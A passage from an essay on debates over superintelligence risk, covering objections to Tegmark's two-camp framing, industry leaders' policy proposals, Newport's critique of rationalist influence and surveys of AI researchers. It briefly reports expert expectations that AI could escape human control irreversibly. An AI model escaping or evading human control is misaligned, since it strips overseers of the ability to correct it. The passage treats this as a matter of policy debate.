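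Several critics thought two camps were too few. Camp B includes both people who would never build superintelligence and people who would build it once it was safe. Tegmark's defenders replied that both groups want the same thing now, which is true, but they could disagree about when to lift a halt if one succeeded. Another reader in the LessWrong discussion wanted the world to seek global coordination while also preparing for a rushed outcome, and thought a fairly responsible company should not stop alone. Scott Alexander holds nearly the same views. People with these views would have to choose between two parts of one strategy to answer Tegmark's question.

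An OpenAI employee objected on more practical grounds that there is no agreed definition of superintelligence, or of what separates work on it from other AI research, and that a prohibition might drive development into secrecy. Tegmark answers that campaigners should establish the goal first and leave the legal definitions until governments want to act. This is reasonable for a petition, but anyone drafting a law faces the same difficulty, as the British and American bills have shown. Another reader pointed out that consensus can work without law. In 1975 biologists agreed at Asilomar to restrict experiments on recombinant DNA, though they did not have to restrain a trillion-dollar industry.

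Some objected to the title more than to the distinction. They feared that asking people to choose a side would entrench the sides and make individual claims harder to discuss.

Events since then have weakened Tegmark's link between the camps and policy. Amodei now wants binding rules for all frontier companies, including powers to block training. The company leaders also disagree about what to do. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) describes two weeks of July 2026 in which Hassabis proposed a standards body funded by the industry and overseen by the government, Amodei asked for mandatory safety tests, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, defended open models. Christiano fits neither camp well. In September he saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term (quoted in Chivers, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, 2026),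 yet he has stayed on the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

Tegmark is right that a person's attitude to racing is more informative than their p(doom). But hardly anyone in this dispute says racing is good. Many would accept a global stop and disagree only about what careful developers should do if there isn't one.

### Critics who see a single camp

These distinctions matter little to some outsiders. In a New York Times column that Singal quotes and disputes in *Will AI Kill You?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport argues that AI leaders who warn of catastrophe are repeating assumptions from the rationalist movement, which grew up around Yudkowsky and takes rapid, world-changing progress in AI for granted. He does not think they are reporting evidence that others lack.

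Newport is right that MIRI and many company researchers share a history. They read the same early arguments, worked in the same offices and often drew on the same funders, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the same number of independent judgements would be. Funding has also raised doubts about the surveys. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, 38% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, at 10% or more. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes researchers who suspected the survey of an alarmist bias, partly because organisations that promote effective altruism had helped fund the group that ran it.

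In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most about AI, and only 3% named an existential risk. This is compatible with the 38%, since someone can see a one-in-ten chance of disaster and still worry more about surveillance or fraud. But it means MIRI and Amodei are both unusual in making extinction central to policy.

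The critics are wrong to dismiss a belief because of its origin. Singal points out that the eccentricity of the people giving a warning has no bearing on its truth, and that Huang, whose calmer view Newport prefers, earns a fortune from AI chips. Some of the evidence also comes from outside the movement. The break-in that Hugging Face discovered was real regardless of what anyone there had read. A third of the national security professionals in the Institute for Security and Technology's survey expected AI to escape human control irreversibly within ten years, and most people in that profession have no obvious tie to the rationalists.
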